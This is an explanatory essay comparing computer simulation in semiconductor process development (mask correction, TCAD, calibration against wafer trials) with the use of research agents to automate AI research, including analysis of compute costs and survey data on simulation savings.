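# Computing in Place of Chip Experiments as a Model for Automating AI Research

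## What is being compared?

Semiconductor process development is the work of finding the manufacturing steps and settings that turn a circuit design into working chips. Engineers do this mainly by experiment. They process a silicon wafer, measure the result, change something and try again. For decades chipmakers have also used computer models to predict some of those results, which lets them process fewer wafers. AI research also proceeds by trial and measurement, and AI companies now hand a growing part of it to AI systems. Because computing takes over part of the research process in both cases, chip development is an obvious place to look for evidence about automating AI research. However, a chip simulator replaces the experiment, whereas an AI system that does research replaces the researcher and still needs the experiment to be run.

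### From a design to a finished wafer

A chip starts as a data file containing a separate pattern for each of its layers. GlobalFoundries, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, checks that the design obeys the rules of its manufacturing process, refines the shapes to suit its equipment, and then makes the masks or sends the data to a specialist mask maker (GlobalFoundries, 2021). A mask is a glass plate patterned with chrome lines, and a lithography machine projects its image onto the wafer. The refining step is optical proximity correction (OPC), which shifts the edges of mask shapes to cancel predicted printing errors. OPC is the main form of computational lithography, which uses software to predict how a mask will print and to change the mask so that the printed pattern matches the design.

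Printing works somewhat like darkroom photography. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive polymer and exposes it through the mask. Developing the polymer leaves a pattern that protects some areas of the surface while the next step etches the bare areas or drives atoms into them. The cycle then repeats with another mask. A wafer of advanced logic chips may go through this cycle 80 or more times, according to *Semiconductor device manufacture*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, puts the total at 600 to 1,000 steps or more, including all the depositions, etches and cleans.

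Engineers must find the right settings for many of those steps. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes how they do this for plasma etching, which uses an energized gas to cut into the wafer. The engineer chooses a recipe, which sets the pressure, power levels, gas flows and wafer temperature. After the run, electron microscopy shows the shape of the etched feature. The engineer compares it with the shape the chip needs and picks the next recipe, usually by changing only one or two settings. Engineers typically test about a hundred recipes out of what may be many trillions.

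Each such test is a wafer trial, a physical experiment in which engineers process and measure silicon wafers to test a recipe, mask or device. A trial's cost depends on how much of the manufacturing sequence it covers. For a single plasma step, Kanarik and colleagues estimate more than $1,000 for the wafer, equipment time and microscopy. Their employer, the equipment maker Lam Research, says each recipe takes half a day. A hundred such trials would cost over $100,000, and this is only one of hundreds of steps. The cost-to-target, which is the total spending needed to reach a fixed technical goal, is more useful than the price of one trial because it also counts the failures along the way.

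A trial that needs a finished device takes far longer. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a factory needs on average 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, which came to roughly 40 days for chips of the 28-nanometer generation and 80 to 85 days for the 7-nanometer generation. If the trial needs a new mask, making it adds about 7 days at 28 nanometers and an expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nanometers, according to an industry survey. The Semiconductor Engineering article predates production use of extreme ultraviolet lithography. A manager at ASML, which makes lithography machines, expected that technology to take at least a month off the 80 to 85 days, which would still leave weeks. Much of the factory time is spent waiting, because wafers travel in lots of 25, no wafer moves on until the whole lot has finished a step, and the lots queue for busy machines. An engineer who alters an early step and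 wants to see its effect on a working transistor has to wait through most of this process.

### From an idea to a trained model

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes largely from training, a process that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program does well on a body of data. Research on such models starts with an idea, such as a different arrangement of the network or a different mixture of data. A researcher turns the idea into code, launches a training run on specialized chips, and then measures the model's error rate, its score on a test, or how fast it trained. Based on the result, the researcher decides whether to keep the change, drop it, or try it at a larger scale.

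Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The paper also describes a small version of the whole cycle, which Anthropic uses to test each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

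A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks such as writing code, launching experiments and reading results. Many of its experiments are proxy runs, small training runs that researchers use to predict the result of a larger one.

AI experiments are expensive at the large companies, even though nothing in this cycle requires a wafer or a microscope. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it paid for the final training of released models. The share was about 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars, but they suggest that most of the spending at all three companies went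 to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

Large training runs are also slow. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach nine months around 2027, which is longer than a wafer spends in the factory. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than nine months don't make economic sense.

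### Two inputs, and two uses of computing

Economists who study the automation of AI research usually describe that research as a production process with inputs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use two inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking and engineering that people or AI systems contribute to research. Research compute is the computing used to run AI experiments, which excludes computing used to serve customers or run research agents.

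Their model makes the distinction exact. Suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Then the total supply of cognitive labor is

$$L = H + \frac{A \, K_{inf}}{c}$$

where $H$ is human labor, $K_{inf}$ is the amount of computing available for running trained models, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $c$ is the computing it takes to run one AI researcher. The fraction is therefore a headcount of artificial researchers. Research compute does not appear in the formula at all; it enters the model separately, as the other input. If a company doubles the computing that runs its agents, it has twice as many artificial researchers and exactly as many chips for their experiments as before. How far the extra researchers can make up for the missing experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another.

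The premise that an AI system fully replaces a researcher goes beyond what Anthropic claims for Claude, which is still worse than people at choosing goals. But the accounting of labor and compute doesn't depend on that premise, because an agent that does half of a researcher's job also adds labor without changing the amount of research compute.

The word "compute" covers several things, and arguments about automation often switch between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that people most often mean the computing that trains a model and sometimes mean the computing that runs experiments, whereas its own model concerns the conditions under which AI labor can replace human labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing as three separate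 inputs, and reports that no public data exist on what AI companies spend on the AI researchers. It also quotes an OpenAI announcement of July 2026 that the share of "research compute" going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI counts the agents' computing as research compute, whereas the definition above excludes it.

Chip development fits the same two-input scheme. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which deals with technological research in general, divides research effort into cognitive labor and a combination of physical labor and physical capital. Reactors, masks and microscopes are physical inputs to chip development, and the chips that run experiments play the same role in AI research.

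### Which part of the cycle the computer takes over

An etching engineer chooses a recipe, processes the wafer, measures it, decides what to do next, and repeats the cycle. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) simulates manufacturing steps and the electrical behavior of the resulting devices. A TCAD simulator predicts a recipe's result, so it replaces the processing and measuring, but the engineer still chooses the recipe and decides what to do next. According to Lam Research, a simulated recipe costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes, against $1,000 and half a day in the laboratory. The company puts the cost of programming the simulator for this etching application at $100,000, while a laboratory reactor costs over $1 million. Simulated results may differ from laboratory results, but Lam Research argues in its slides that there is much to learn from virtual worlds that are "not precisely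 predictive".

A research agent covers the opposite stages. It writes the code, starts the run, reads the result and, within limits, picks the next step. The run still uses the company's chips, as it would for a human researcher. Anthropic says that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time" but still takes compute. In one of its projects, agents spent a combined 800 hours on a safety problem and used roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, so they saved researchers' time.

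The division is imperfect. Kanarik and colleagues, for instance, tested algorithms that choose recipes, which is the engineer's part of the job. Whitfill and Wu point out that more labor might reduce the need for experiments, because a researcher with more time can design and select them more carefully. Still, the two fields differ enough in their main use of computing to separate them on four points.

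| | Chip process development | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What computing replaces | Some wafer trials and trial masks | Part of researchers' cognitive labor |
| What remains scarce | Factory time, measurements, experienced engineers | Research compute, and judgment about which problems matter |
| What the computation must be checked against | Measurements on real wafers | Full-size models, and their behavior in use |
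| Who pays for the extra computing | Chipmakers; public money supports much of the underlying modeling | AI companies, largely with investors' money |

As for the row on checking, a chip simulator is useful only after calibration, which means adjusting its parameters until its output matches physical measurements. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2013), a chapter of the chip industry's joint technology roadmap, called simulation one of the few methods that can reduce development time and cost, but it also named experimental validation as a key difficulty in most areas of modeling. Many physical effects act at once in a single process, and without well-chosen experiments to separate them, a modeler ends up with a simulator that reproduces old data but cannot predict new results. The reality gap is the difference between what a simulation or test predicts and what happens in the system it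 stands for.

A small AI training run does not obviously have such a gap, since the small model it produces is a real model. But researchers seldom care about the small model for its own sake. In the Anthropic safety project, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that the company sells. How far the history applies depends heavily on whether this is essentially the same problem chipmakers faced or a milder one.

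In the supply chain ITRS described, government and project grants fund the universities and research institutes that develop most new modeling methods. Software vendors turn these methods into commercial tools, which chipmakers adapt and apply. According to the chapter, a shortage of research funds had delayed several planned improvements. AI companies operate on a much larger scale. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The money comes largely from outside investors, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would bring in $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and lose $5.2 billion, so revenue would have covered less than half of its expenses.

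The other possible uses of the money matter more than its source. The computer that ran the etching simulation could not have etched a wafer, but a chip that runs a research agent could often run an experiment instead. Agents and experiments therefore compete for the same budget, and sometimes for the same hardware.

### Three tests of the parallel

How much the chipmakers' record says about AI research depends on the answers to three questions.

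1. **Did computing remove trials?** For chipmakers this is a matter of counting the masks and wafers that simulation made unnecessary. For AI it asks whether laboratories can reach the same result with less research compute.
2. **Did computing remove labor?** The evidence here is the number of engineers or researchers, and what they spend their days on.
3. **Does the same checking problem arise in AI?** If a cheap AI experiment can mislead in the way an uncalibrated simulator can, laboratories will have to keep paying for expensive ones.

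The answers can differ. A chipmaker might avoid thousands of wafer trials and still employ more engineers than before, either because somebody has to build and calibrate the models or because the savings go into a harder process. That history would be a poor guide to jobs at AI companies, since chip simulators never did the engineer's part of the cycle. It could still be a good guide to proxy runs. Chipmakers have decades of practice at judging how far to trust a cheap substitute for an expensive experiment, and that problem is the same whether an engineer or an agent designed the experiment.

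## How does computation replace a trial mask?

Mask correction is one place to look for trials that computing removed. In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) call computational lithography by far the largest computing workload in chip manufacturing. They work at imec, a chip research center in Belgium, and at NVIDIA, which designs AI processors and develops software for mask correction.

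### Why a mask does not print as drawn

Light spreads out as it passes through a mask's fine pattern. To copy the pattern perfectly, the lens would have to collect all of this light and recombine it on the wafer. *How to make lithography patterns print* (De Bisschop, 2015) explains that a lens of finite size cannot do this, so the image differs from the mask. Corners come out round, the ends of lines fall short, and a line's width depends on what lies next to it. The distortion gets worse as the features shrink.

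Engineers estimate the smallest feature a machine can print with the formula

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $R$ is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, $NA$, measures the range of angles over which the lens can collect light. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else, including how the machine lights the mask, the light-sensitive polymer on the wafer (the resist), and the corrections to the mask. A machine that uses 193-nanometer light, with water between the lens and the wafer, reaches a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a $k_1$ of 0.28, its smallest line is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometers, roughly a fifth of the wavelength. If $k_1$ were 0.6, its smallest line would be 86 nanometers.

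A chipmaker that wants smaller features can buy a machine with a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture, or it can lower $k_1$. The physical lower limit on $k_1$ is 0.25 for repeating lines in a single exposure, which corresponds to a feature size of 36 nanometers on this machine. Mask correction helps chipmakers work close to that limit.

Extreme ultraviolet machines use a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometers, but still need correction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues printed lines that repeat every 28 nanometers with an aperture of 0.33, which gives a $k_1$ of about 0.34. The machines also add distortions of their own. Their masks reflect light that arrives at a slight tilt, so horizontal and vertical lines of the same width print differently.

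### The correction loop

OPC software first cuts the outline of every shape on the mask into short segments. It then follows the steps below, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe for their own system. *MaskOpt* (2025), a collection of masks for training AI models, describes much the same steps.

1. Simulate the image that the current mask would cast on the wafer.
2. Apply a resist model, which predicts where the polymer would stay and where it would wash away.
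3. Measure how far each predicted edge lies from the edge in the design. This distance is the edge placement error.
4. Work out how far to move each mask segment, inward or outward, to reduce its error.
5. Reject any move that would leave shapes too thin or too close together for the mask maker, and go back to the first step with the new mask.

For the first step, De Bisschop gives the approximation

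$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_n c_n \left| M(x,y) \otimes \phi_n(x,y) \right|^2$$

where $I$ is the brightness at each point and $M$ is the mask, with a value of 1 where light passes and 0 where it does not. Each $\phi_n$ is a fixed pattern of blur that the software calculates from the optics. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the software applies this blur across the whole mask, and the weights $c_n$ say how much each blurred copy contributes. Because the blur patterns don't depend on the mask, the software calculates them once and reuses them everywhere. The weights also shrink as $n$ grows, so it can drop the later terms. This makes it possible to simulate a whole mask, at some cost in accuracy.

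The resist model in the second step can be simple. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues blur the image again to account for chemicals spreading through the resist, then draw the predicted edge wherever the result crosses a threshold.

Each pass of the loop brings the predicted print closer to the design without using a wafer. As an invented example, suppose that an edge would print 3 nanometers from its target and that each pass corrects 70 percent of the remaining error. The first pass leaves an error of 0.9 nanometers, the second 0.27 and the third 0.08.

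Real edges are harder to correct because moving one changes the light that falls on its neighbors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a conventional correction loop to produce training examples for an AI model, and the loop took 16 passes. In some places, a small change to the mask produces a disproportionately large change on the wafer. Near the wide power lines in one layer, they found it safest to switch off part of the correction.

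### Fitting the model to wafers

The software can calculate the optical image largely from known properties of the machine. It cannot do the same for the resist, because even the most detailed simulators do not fully capture the resist's chemistry. De Bisschop therefore describes the resist model as essentially empirical.

To calibrate the model, engineers design a test mask with many simple patterns, such as lines at different spacings and gaps between line ends. They print the mask on wafers, measure the results with an electron microscope, and fit the model to those measurements. Then they compare the model with a second set of measurements not used in the fitting. In one of De Bisschop's examples, from the 20-nanometer generation, the model predicted 96 percent of the line-end gaps in the fitting set to within 2.5 nanometers, but only 85 percent of those in the second set. He also warns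 that a low average error can hide a complete failure on a small group of patterns.

Most of the effort goes into measurement. In Semiconductor Digest's *OPC model separability speeds computational lithography* (2008), engineers from the lithography software company Brion and its parent ASML wrote that exposing the test wafers could take less than an hour, but measuring thousands of features and cleaning up the data easily took many weeks, if not months. Fitting the model took days.

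Computation has reduced this work in at least two ways. First, engineers can use simulated images to choose test patterns that differ in useful ways and skip near-duplicates. De Bisschop reports that a model fitted to about 150 patterns had an average error only about 10 percent larger than one fitted to almost 4,000. Using fewer patterns reduces microscope time and data cleaning, but not the number of test masks, since one mask can hold them all.

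The second way avoids new calibration wafers. De Bisschop cautions that a fitted model is in general reliable only for the resist, machine settings and mask type that engineers calibrated it for. The Brion and ASML engineers tried to loosen this restriction by keeping the optical part of the model separate from the resist part. They fitted a model at one optical setting, where its typical error was 0.95 nanometers. They then swapped in the optics for four other settings without refitting, and the errors ranged from 0.96 to 1.28 nanometers. Computing did replace a round of calibration wafers here, although the evidence comes from the company that sold the software. The resist stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about a change in the chemistry. The engineers also still had to print wafers at the new settings to check the predictions.

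### Checking a mask before it exists

After the loop finishes, a separate program simulates the corrected layout to find hotspots, the places that are likely to fail. It simulates printing with the machine slightly out of focus or with slightly too much or too little light, because a line that prints well under ideal conditions may break under ordinary variation. If engineers find a hotspot, they can change the correction, or even the design, before anyone makes the mask.

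This check is the clearest case of computation replacing a trial mask. Without it, the chipmaker would find the hotspot only after making the mask, printing a wafer and inspecting it. Finding a hotspot early can save the week or more it takes to make a new mask.

But the check covers only the effects that the model includes. De Bisschop shows a short trench that almost disappeared from the finished pattern when the machine was 50 nanometers out of focus. The resist's sloping side caused this, and a standard model cannot represent the slope because it treats the resist as flat. Engineers could explain the failure afterward with a slower, more detailed simulator, but they wanted the ordinary software to catch such failures before the mask was made. They had no proven way to collect enough measurements of resist profiles to calibrate that software. Chipmakers therefore also inspect printed wafers,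 and De Bisschop says either check usually sends engineers back to an earlier step.

Engineers also combine simulation with wafer trials within a single task. One example is the placement of assist features, extra shapes on the mask that make nearby lines print more reliably but must not print themselves. De Bisschop's group put many candidate arrangements on a test mask, printed it, and discarded every arrangement whose extra shapes showed up on the wafer. A simulator then ranked the rest by how well they tolerated focus errors, so the group only had to measure the best ones in a second round of wafer trials.

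### Which trials would have happened anyway?

Most mask correction is new work that computing made possible, so counting every simulation as a trial avoided would overstate the savings. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues corrected 1.6 billion shapes on 25 test layouts with a total area of just 22 square millimeters. A person who spent one second on each shape, without a break, would need about 50 years. Nobody ever corrected masks edge by edge at this scale by hand or by printing one attempt after another. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also write that early generations of chips needed little or no correction because their features were large compared with the wavelength. Without all this computing, chipmakers would probably have used larger features or made an earlier and more expensive move to machines with shorter wavelengths.

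The same caution applies to the engineers' own trials. An OPC tool follows a recipe of general settings and special rules for awkward patterns. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) reports that these special rules can run to tens of thousands of lines. Engineers add more whenever they find a large error in a simulation or on a test chip, and a rule that fixes one spot can make another worse.

Li and colleagues gave this job to a research agent built on a language model. The agent reads the recipe and the list of errors, edits the recipe, runs a commercial OPC tool and studies the result. It had ten attempts at each of 20 small pieces of layout. The average worst error fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometers on one type of layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on the other. The agent takes the engineer's place in the cycle, and a simulator replaces the wafer. Making a mask for each attempt would have taken 70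 days per piece of layout, at 7 days a mask, but the attempts shouldn't be counted as masks saved, because no chipmaker would have paid for ten masks to tune a recipe for a square 10 micrometers wide. Every score also came from the simulator, whose model of the process stayed fixed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the new recipes would print better on silicon.

A fair count would therefore include only the masks and wafers that a chipmaker would have made without the software. It would count the hotspots that engineers repair before the mask is made, at least where wafer inspection would have caught them later, and the calibration rounds that a reusable model makes unnecessary, but not the billions of small edge movements.

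### Who used the faster computers, and for what?

In 2023 NVIDIA introduced cuLitho, a software library that moves mask correction from ordinary processors (CPUs) to its own graphics processors (GPUs). eeNews Europe's *TSMC, Synopsys using Nvidia's AI-capable cuLitho for production* reports that a typical set of masks takes 30 million or more CPU hours, equal to one processor running for over 3,400 years. NVIDIA estimates that all such work takes tens of billions of CPU hours a year, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use*.

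The large speedups reported for cuLitho come from NVIDIA and its partners. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that, in tests with the chipmaker TSMC, the library had run 45 times faster on masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster on conventional masks with straight edges. In the 2026 study with imec, which used 25 layouts, GPUs ran the correction 34 times faster than CPUs on average, and 57 times faster with help from an AI model. The AI model predicts a nearly finished mask from the design, which halves the number of passes the loop needs. The usual simulation and mask rules still determine the final mask, so a poor prediction should slow the correction more than it reduces accuracy. The comparison excludes the model's training time.

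The gains reported from production are much smaller. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC was using cuLitho and put the improvement over CPUs at 20 to 50 percent in "cost effectiveness or cycle time". This is consistent with the earlier tests because they measured something different. A GPU system costs far more than a CPU server, and a production cycle may contain steps that the GPUs don't accelerate. Even in the imec study's projection for a busy factory, where correction runs 57 times faster, the computing cost per mask layer falls only by a factor of 5.7. The production figure is still the better guide to what a chipmaker gains today, though it too comes from the supplier.

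Neither the announcement nor the imec study reports how many masks or wafer trials the faster software avoided. The study does show that some of the freed computing went to correcting the mask for focus errors. Its CPU baseline corrected the mask only for perfect focus, because including focus errors would have required too much computation. On GPUs, the researchers corrected for three focus conditions at once, which made the AI-assisted run about 2.4 times as long and reduced the speedup from 57 times to 24 times.

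They then made masks and printed wafers to see whether the extra correction was worth it. On average, the range of focus over which the patterns printed acceptably grew from 59 to 80 nanometers. The error in the width of printed features fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometers, or 19 percent. Simulation had predicted that edge placement errors would shrink by a factor of 1.6, or about 38 percent. Width and edge position are different quantities, so comparing these numbers doesn't give a clean measure of the reality gap, but it shows why the researchers wanted silicon measurements before calling the result definitive. Those measurements took 7,350 microscope images. The gain came from the additional correction, so a CPU running the same correction for long enough should have produced a similar mask.

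In this case, faster computing made a finer correction possible, which led to another wafer experiment. A mask that tolerates larger focus errors might fail less often and so need fewer revisions, but chipmakers can also use the extra tolerance to print smaller features, which makes printing difficult again. Ordinary production could also need fewer masks. When a single exposure cannot print a dense layer, chipmakers divide the pattern among two or more masks and repeat the lithography for each. The imec researchers chose their layouts to try to print such layers from a single mask. If that works in a factory, every product that uses the layer will need fewer masks and less processing, even if engineers run as many trials as before to develop it.

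## How many wafer experiments does process simulation replace?

The most direct evidence is a survey in JEITA's *モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), a report on modeling and simulation from the roadmap committee of Japan's electronics industry association. Engineers at eight Japanese chipmakers estimated that, in past projects where simulation had helped, it had reduced the number of trial wafers and trial experiments by an average of 27 to 28 percent. Because the engineers described only successes, simulation probably replaced a smaller share of experiments across all their projects.

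The saving is only about a quarter because engineers would never have run most of the simulated trials on wafers, as was also true of mask correction, and because calibrating the software uses wafers too.

### From process steps to an electrical curve

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls how much current flows through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. Chipmakers form the source and drain by adding dopants, atoms such as boron or arsenic that change how silicon conducts. Where these atoms end up strongly affects how the switch behaves, and much of the computation in a TCAD run goes toward predicting it.

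The engineer gives the simulator the manufacturing steps in factory order, with the settings for each. The simulator represents a small piece of the wafer as a mesh of points and updates the mesh after every step.

1. **Deposition and etching.** The simulator calculates how much material reaches or leaves each part of the surface, which gives the shape of the structure.
2. **Implantation.** In the factory, a machine fires dopant ions into the silicon. The simulator predicts where they stop, either with a formula for their typical distribution or by following many random ions one at a time. The 2005 edition of the ITRS modeling chapter describes a move toward the slower random method as engineers demand more accuracy.
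3. **Oxidation.** Oxygen moves into the silicon and reacts with it to form an insulating layer. The growing layer flows and puts the material around it under stress, so the simulator has to calculate chemistry and mechanics together.
4. **Annealing.** Heat repairs the damage from implantation and makes the dopants electrically active. It also makes them spread.

In its simplest form, the equation for this spreading is

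$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (D \, \nabla C)$$

where $C$ is the concentration of dopant at a point and $D$, the diffusivity, measures how easily the dopant moves. Dopants drift from crowded regions to emptier ones, and the distance they cover grows with $\sqrt{Dt}$. Heating the wafer for four times as long therefore doubles the spread. Real anneals are harder to predict because implantation knocks silicon atoms out of place, and the resulting defects affect how the dopants move. The defects can also move several orders of magnitude faster than the process as a whole, so the solver has to handle very different time scales at once.

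When the last step finishes, the simulator has a predicted structure, with a shape, a dopant concentration at each point and a pattern of mechanical stress. A device simulator then applies voltages to this structure. It first needs the electric potential $\varphi$, which follows from the charge:

$$\nabla \cdot (\varepsilon \, \nabla \varphi) = -q \, (p - n + N_D - N_A)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ describes how the material responds to an electric field and $q$ is the charge of one electron in absolute value. The densities of electrons and of holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges, are $n$ and $p$. The last two terms, $N_D$ and $N_A$, are the concentrations of the two types of active dopant, and they come straight from the process simulation. The electron current is then

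$$J_n = -q \, \mu_n \, n \, \nabla \varphi + q \, D_n \, \nabla n$$

where $\mu_n$ says how readily electrons move in a field and $D_n$ is their own diffusivity. A similar equation covers the holes. The potential moves the charges, and the moving charges alter the potential, so the solver goes back and forth until the two agree. It repeats the calculation at a series of gate voltages. Plotting current against voltage gives the electrical curve, from which engineers read the current when the switch is on, the leakage when it is off, and the threshold voltage at which it turns on.

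A small error early in this chain can become a large one at the end. Suppose the simulated dopants are slightly out of place and the predicted threshold voltage is off by 10 millivolts. Leakage depends exponentially on that voltage. If it changes tenfold for every 90 millivolts, which is plausible, the predicted leakage will be off by about 29 percent. The 2007 edition of ITRS similarly set targets for that year of predicting threshold voltage to within 10 millivolts and on-current to within 3 percent, but allowed a 30 percent error for leakage. These targets were for simulators that engineers had already calibrated, and actual simulators may not have met them.

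A TCAD simulation also covers only a tiny part of a chip. The 2005 edition of ITRS estimated that a three-dimensional simulation needs at least about 10,000 mesh points for one device and on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> for a whole chip, and predicted that simulating a whole chip would remain impractical in the long term. Engineers instead simulate a few critical devices and summarize the results in simpler models for circuit designers.

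### Simulating 125 recipes and building ten

Suppose an engineer wants to improve a transistor by adjusting the implantation energy, the dopant dose and the annealing temperature. Each setting has five possible levels, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The engineer simulates all of them and builds only the ten with the best predicted performance.

Lam Research reported that simulating an etching recipe took eight minutes and cost 11 cents. At that rate, all 125 simulations would take about 17 hours and cost about $14. A full transistor simulation can take much longer, but it would still be cheap compared with sending wafers through a factory.

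Without a simulator, an engineer would more likely vary one setting at a time than run all 125 experiments. Trying five energies takes five wafers. Keeping the best energy and trying the four other doses takes four more, and trying the four other temperatures takes another four. The total is 13 wafers, of which the simulator saves three, or 23 percent. It would replace 115 experiments, or 92 percent, only if the engineer had been willing to run all 125.

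If the engineer needs five wafers to calibrate the simulator, the saving disappears, because the study then takes 15 wafers with simulation and 13 without. In this example, simulation then saves wafers only if engineers can reuse the calibration. Two studies of the same size that share it take 25 wafers with simulation and 26 without, and three take 35 with simulation and 39 without.

Even the study that used more wafers may have been worthwhile, because the simulator checks all 125 combinations of settings, while an engineer who varies one setting at a time tests only 13. A high dose might work well only with a low annealing temperature, for instance, and the engineer could easily miss that combination. Part of the simulator's benefit is therefore a better transistor, which a count of avoided wafers doesn't include.

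The engineer builds ten candidates because the simulator's ranking could be wrong. If the simulator overestimates the on-current of every transistor by 5 percent, the order stays the same. But if it overestimates the effect of annealing temperature, it will rank recipes from the wrong end of the temperature range too high, and the best recipe may not be among the ten. For studies of how manufacturing variations affect a device, the 2005 edition of ITRS therefore called for models that predict the direction and size of a change, and treated the absolute values as less important.

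### Why calibration recurs

A simulator contains many numbers that engineers cannot calculate from basic physics, such as the rates at which defects form, combine and disappear. They have to find them by calibration, as they do for an OPC model. The 2007 ITRS called this work time-consuming and delicate, because there are many parameters and a fitting program can settle on values that fit better than similar values but are not the best overall.

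The 2011 edition of ITRS states that TCAD tools need to be recalibrated for each technology generation, because each one brings new materials, dopants and process conditions. Many of the equations carry over, but the values in them may not. For example, chipmakers moved toward very short anneals and low temperatures to keep dopants from spreading. Under those conditions, short-lived clusters of dopants and defects largely determine the result, and a model fitted to longer anneals may contain little information about these clusters. Chipmakers were also considering channels made of other semiconductors, such as germanium and indium gallium arsenide, which would also need new values.

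A good match to old measurements does not guarantee a good prediction. This is easy to show with the diffusivity, which depends on temperature roughly as

$$D = D_0 \, e^{-E/kT}$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $D_0$ and $E$ are the two numbers to calibrate. Suppose that engineers have measured the dopants only after anneals at 1,000 degrees Celsius. They can fit these data perfectly with an $E$ of 3.5 electronvolts. They can fit them just as well with 4.0, as long as they raise $D_0$ to compensate. The two versions of the simulator agree on every existing measurement. For an anneal at 900 degrees, one predicts 21 percent more spread than the other, and at 800 degrees the difference is 53 percent.

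One wafer annealed at 800 degrees would probably show which version is right, while more wafers annealed at 1,000 degrees would not. Choosing which experiments to run is therefore a large part of calibration, and it can matter more than how many are run. Real simulators have many more parameters than this example, so they can be wrong in more ways while still fitting the data. According to the 2007 edition of the ITRS, when engineers try to infer the dopant pattern inside a device from a few measurements, their answer may be one of millions that match equally well.

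ITRS repeatedly asked for models that rest more on physics and need less fitting. Calculations from quantum mechanics can supply some of the numbers these models need, and the roadmap expressed hope that they would help narrow down new materials with fewer experiments. It didn't expect them to make wafer experiments unnecessary. For the reactions between a plasma and a surface, the 2013 edition found a full quantum calculation too demanding and called experimental validation "indispensable" for identifying the main reactions. It described wafer polishing as poorly understood even at a basic level.

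Simulators can also lack a model of part of the process. JEITA gives the example of line edge roughness, the small random waviness along the edge of a printed line. In 2008, a calibrated simulator could calculate how much a given amount of roughness would make transistors differ from one another, which helped engineers decide how much roughness to tolerate. It could not predict how rough the lines would be, so engineers couldn't use it to work out how to change the process to make the lines smoother. Predicting roughness would have required simulating the resist material, which was still a research topic.

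Equipment makers could do the calibration once for all their customers. The 2007 edition of ITRS proposed that they sell each machine with a simulator, or at least with a model whose parameters they had already set. But it said enough data for this could be expected only from a well-characterized and stable process. By then somebody has already run many of the trials, so the model would help customers who adapt the process later more than the engineers who first develop it.

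### What the questionnaire measured

According to JEITA, the Japanese committee proposed around 2000 that the roadmap include a figure for the economic benefit of TCAD, but the proposal failed because nobody had numbers to support one. In 2002, the committee surveyed more than 70 engineers and managers from about ten Japanese companies, who worked on devices and on combining process steps and did not build models themselves. The 2005 edition of ITRS reports that they estimated savings of 26 percent in development time, 30 percent in the number of wafer lots and 34 percent in the number of process options, averaged over their most successful cases.

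The same edition listed a cost reduction of 35 percent for 2005 and 40 percent for every year from 2006. It named the 2002 survey as the basis, although none of the survey's three averages was that high. Its text also called the numbers goals, so the 35 percent is not a measurement of what chipmakers saved in 2005. The 2007 edition of ITRS described the 40 percent more clearly, as a potential saving if engineers use TCAD appropriately.

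In May and June 2008, the roadmap's modeling group ran a larger, international survey. According to the 2011 edition of ITRS, the group's members passed the questionnaire to TCAD users at their own institutions, who replied anonymously over the internet. Most worked at semiconductor companies, and a few at equipment makers and research institutes. The group did not invite the simulators' developers. It received more than 130 valid replies. Sato, Aoki and colleagues (2010) give the exact number as 141 in *ITRS 2009年版のモデリング&シミュレーションの概要*, a set of slides from the Japanese committee. Of these, 63 came from Japan and 78 from Europe, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

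The questionnaire asked users to average the effect of modeling and simulation (M & S) across their success cases. They then gave a percentage to complete the statement "By using M & S, the development/analysis time was reduced by about", and another to complete a statement of the same form about development costs.

The summary of results in the 2011 edition contains a misprint in the averages for 2008, which it gives as "about 32% reduction in development time and about 30% in development time". The two statements concerned time and cost, so the 30 percent must refer to cost.

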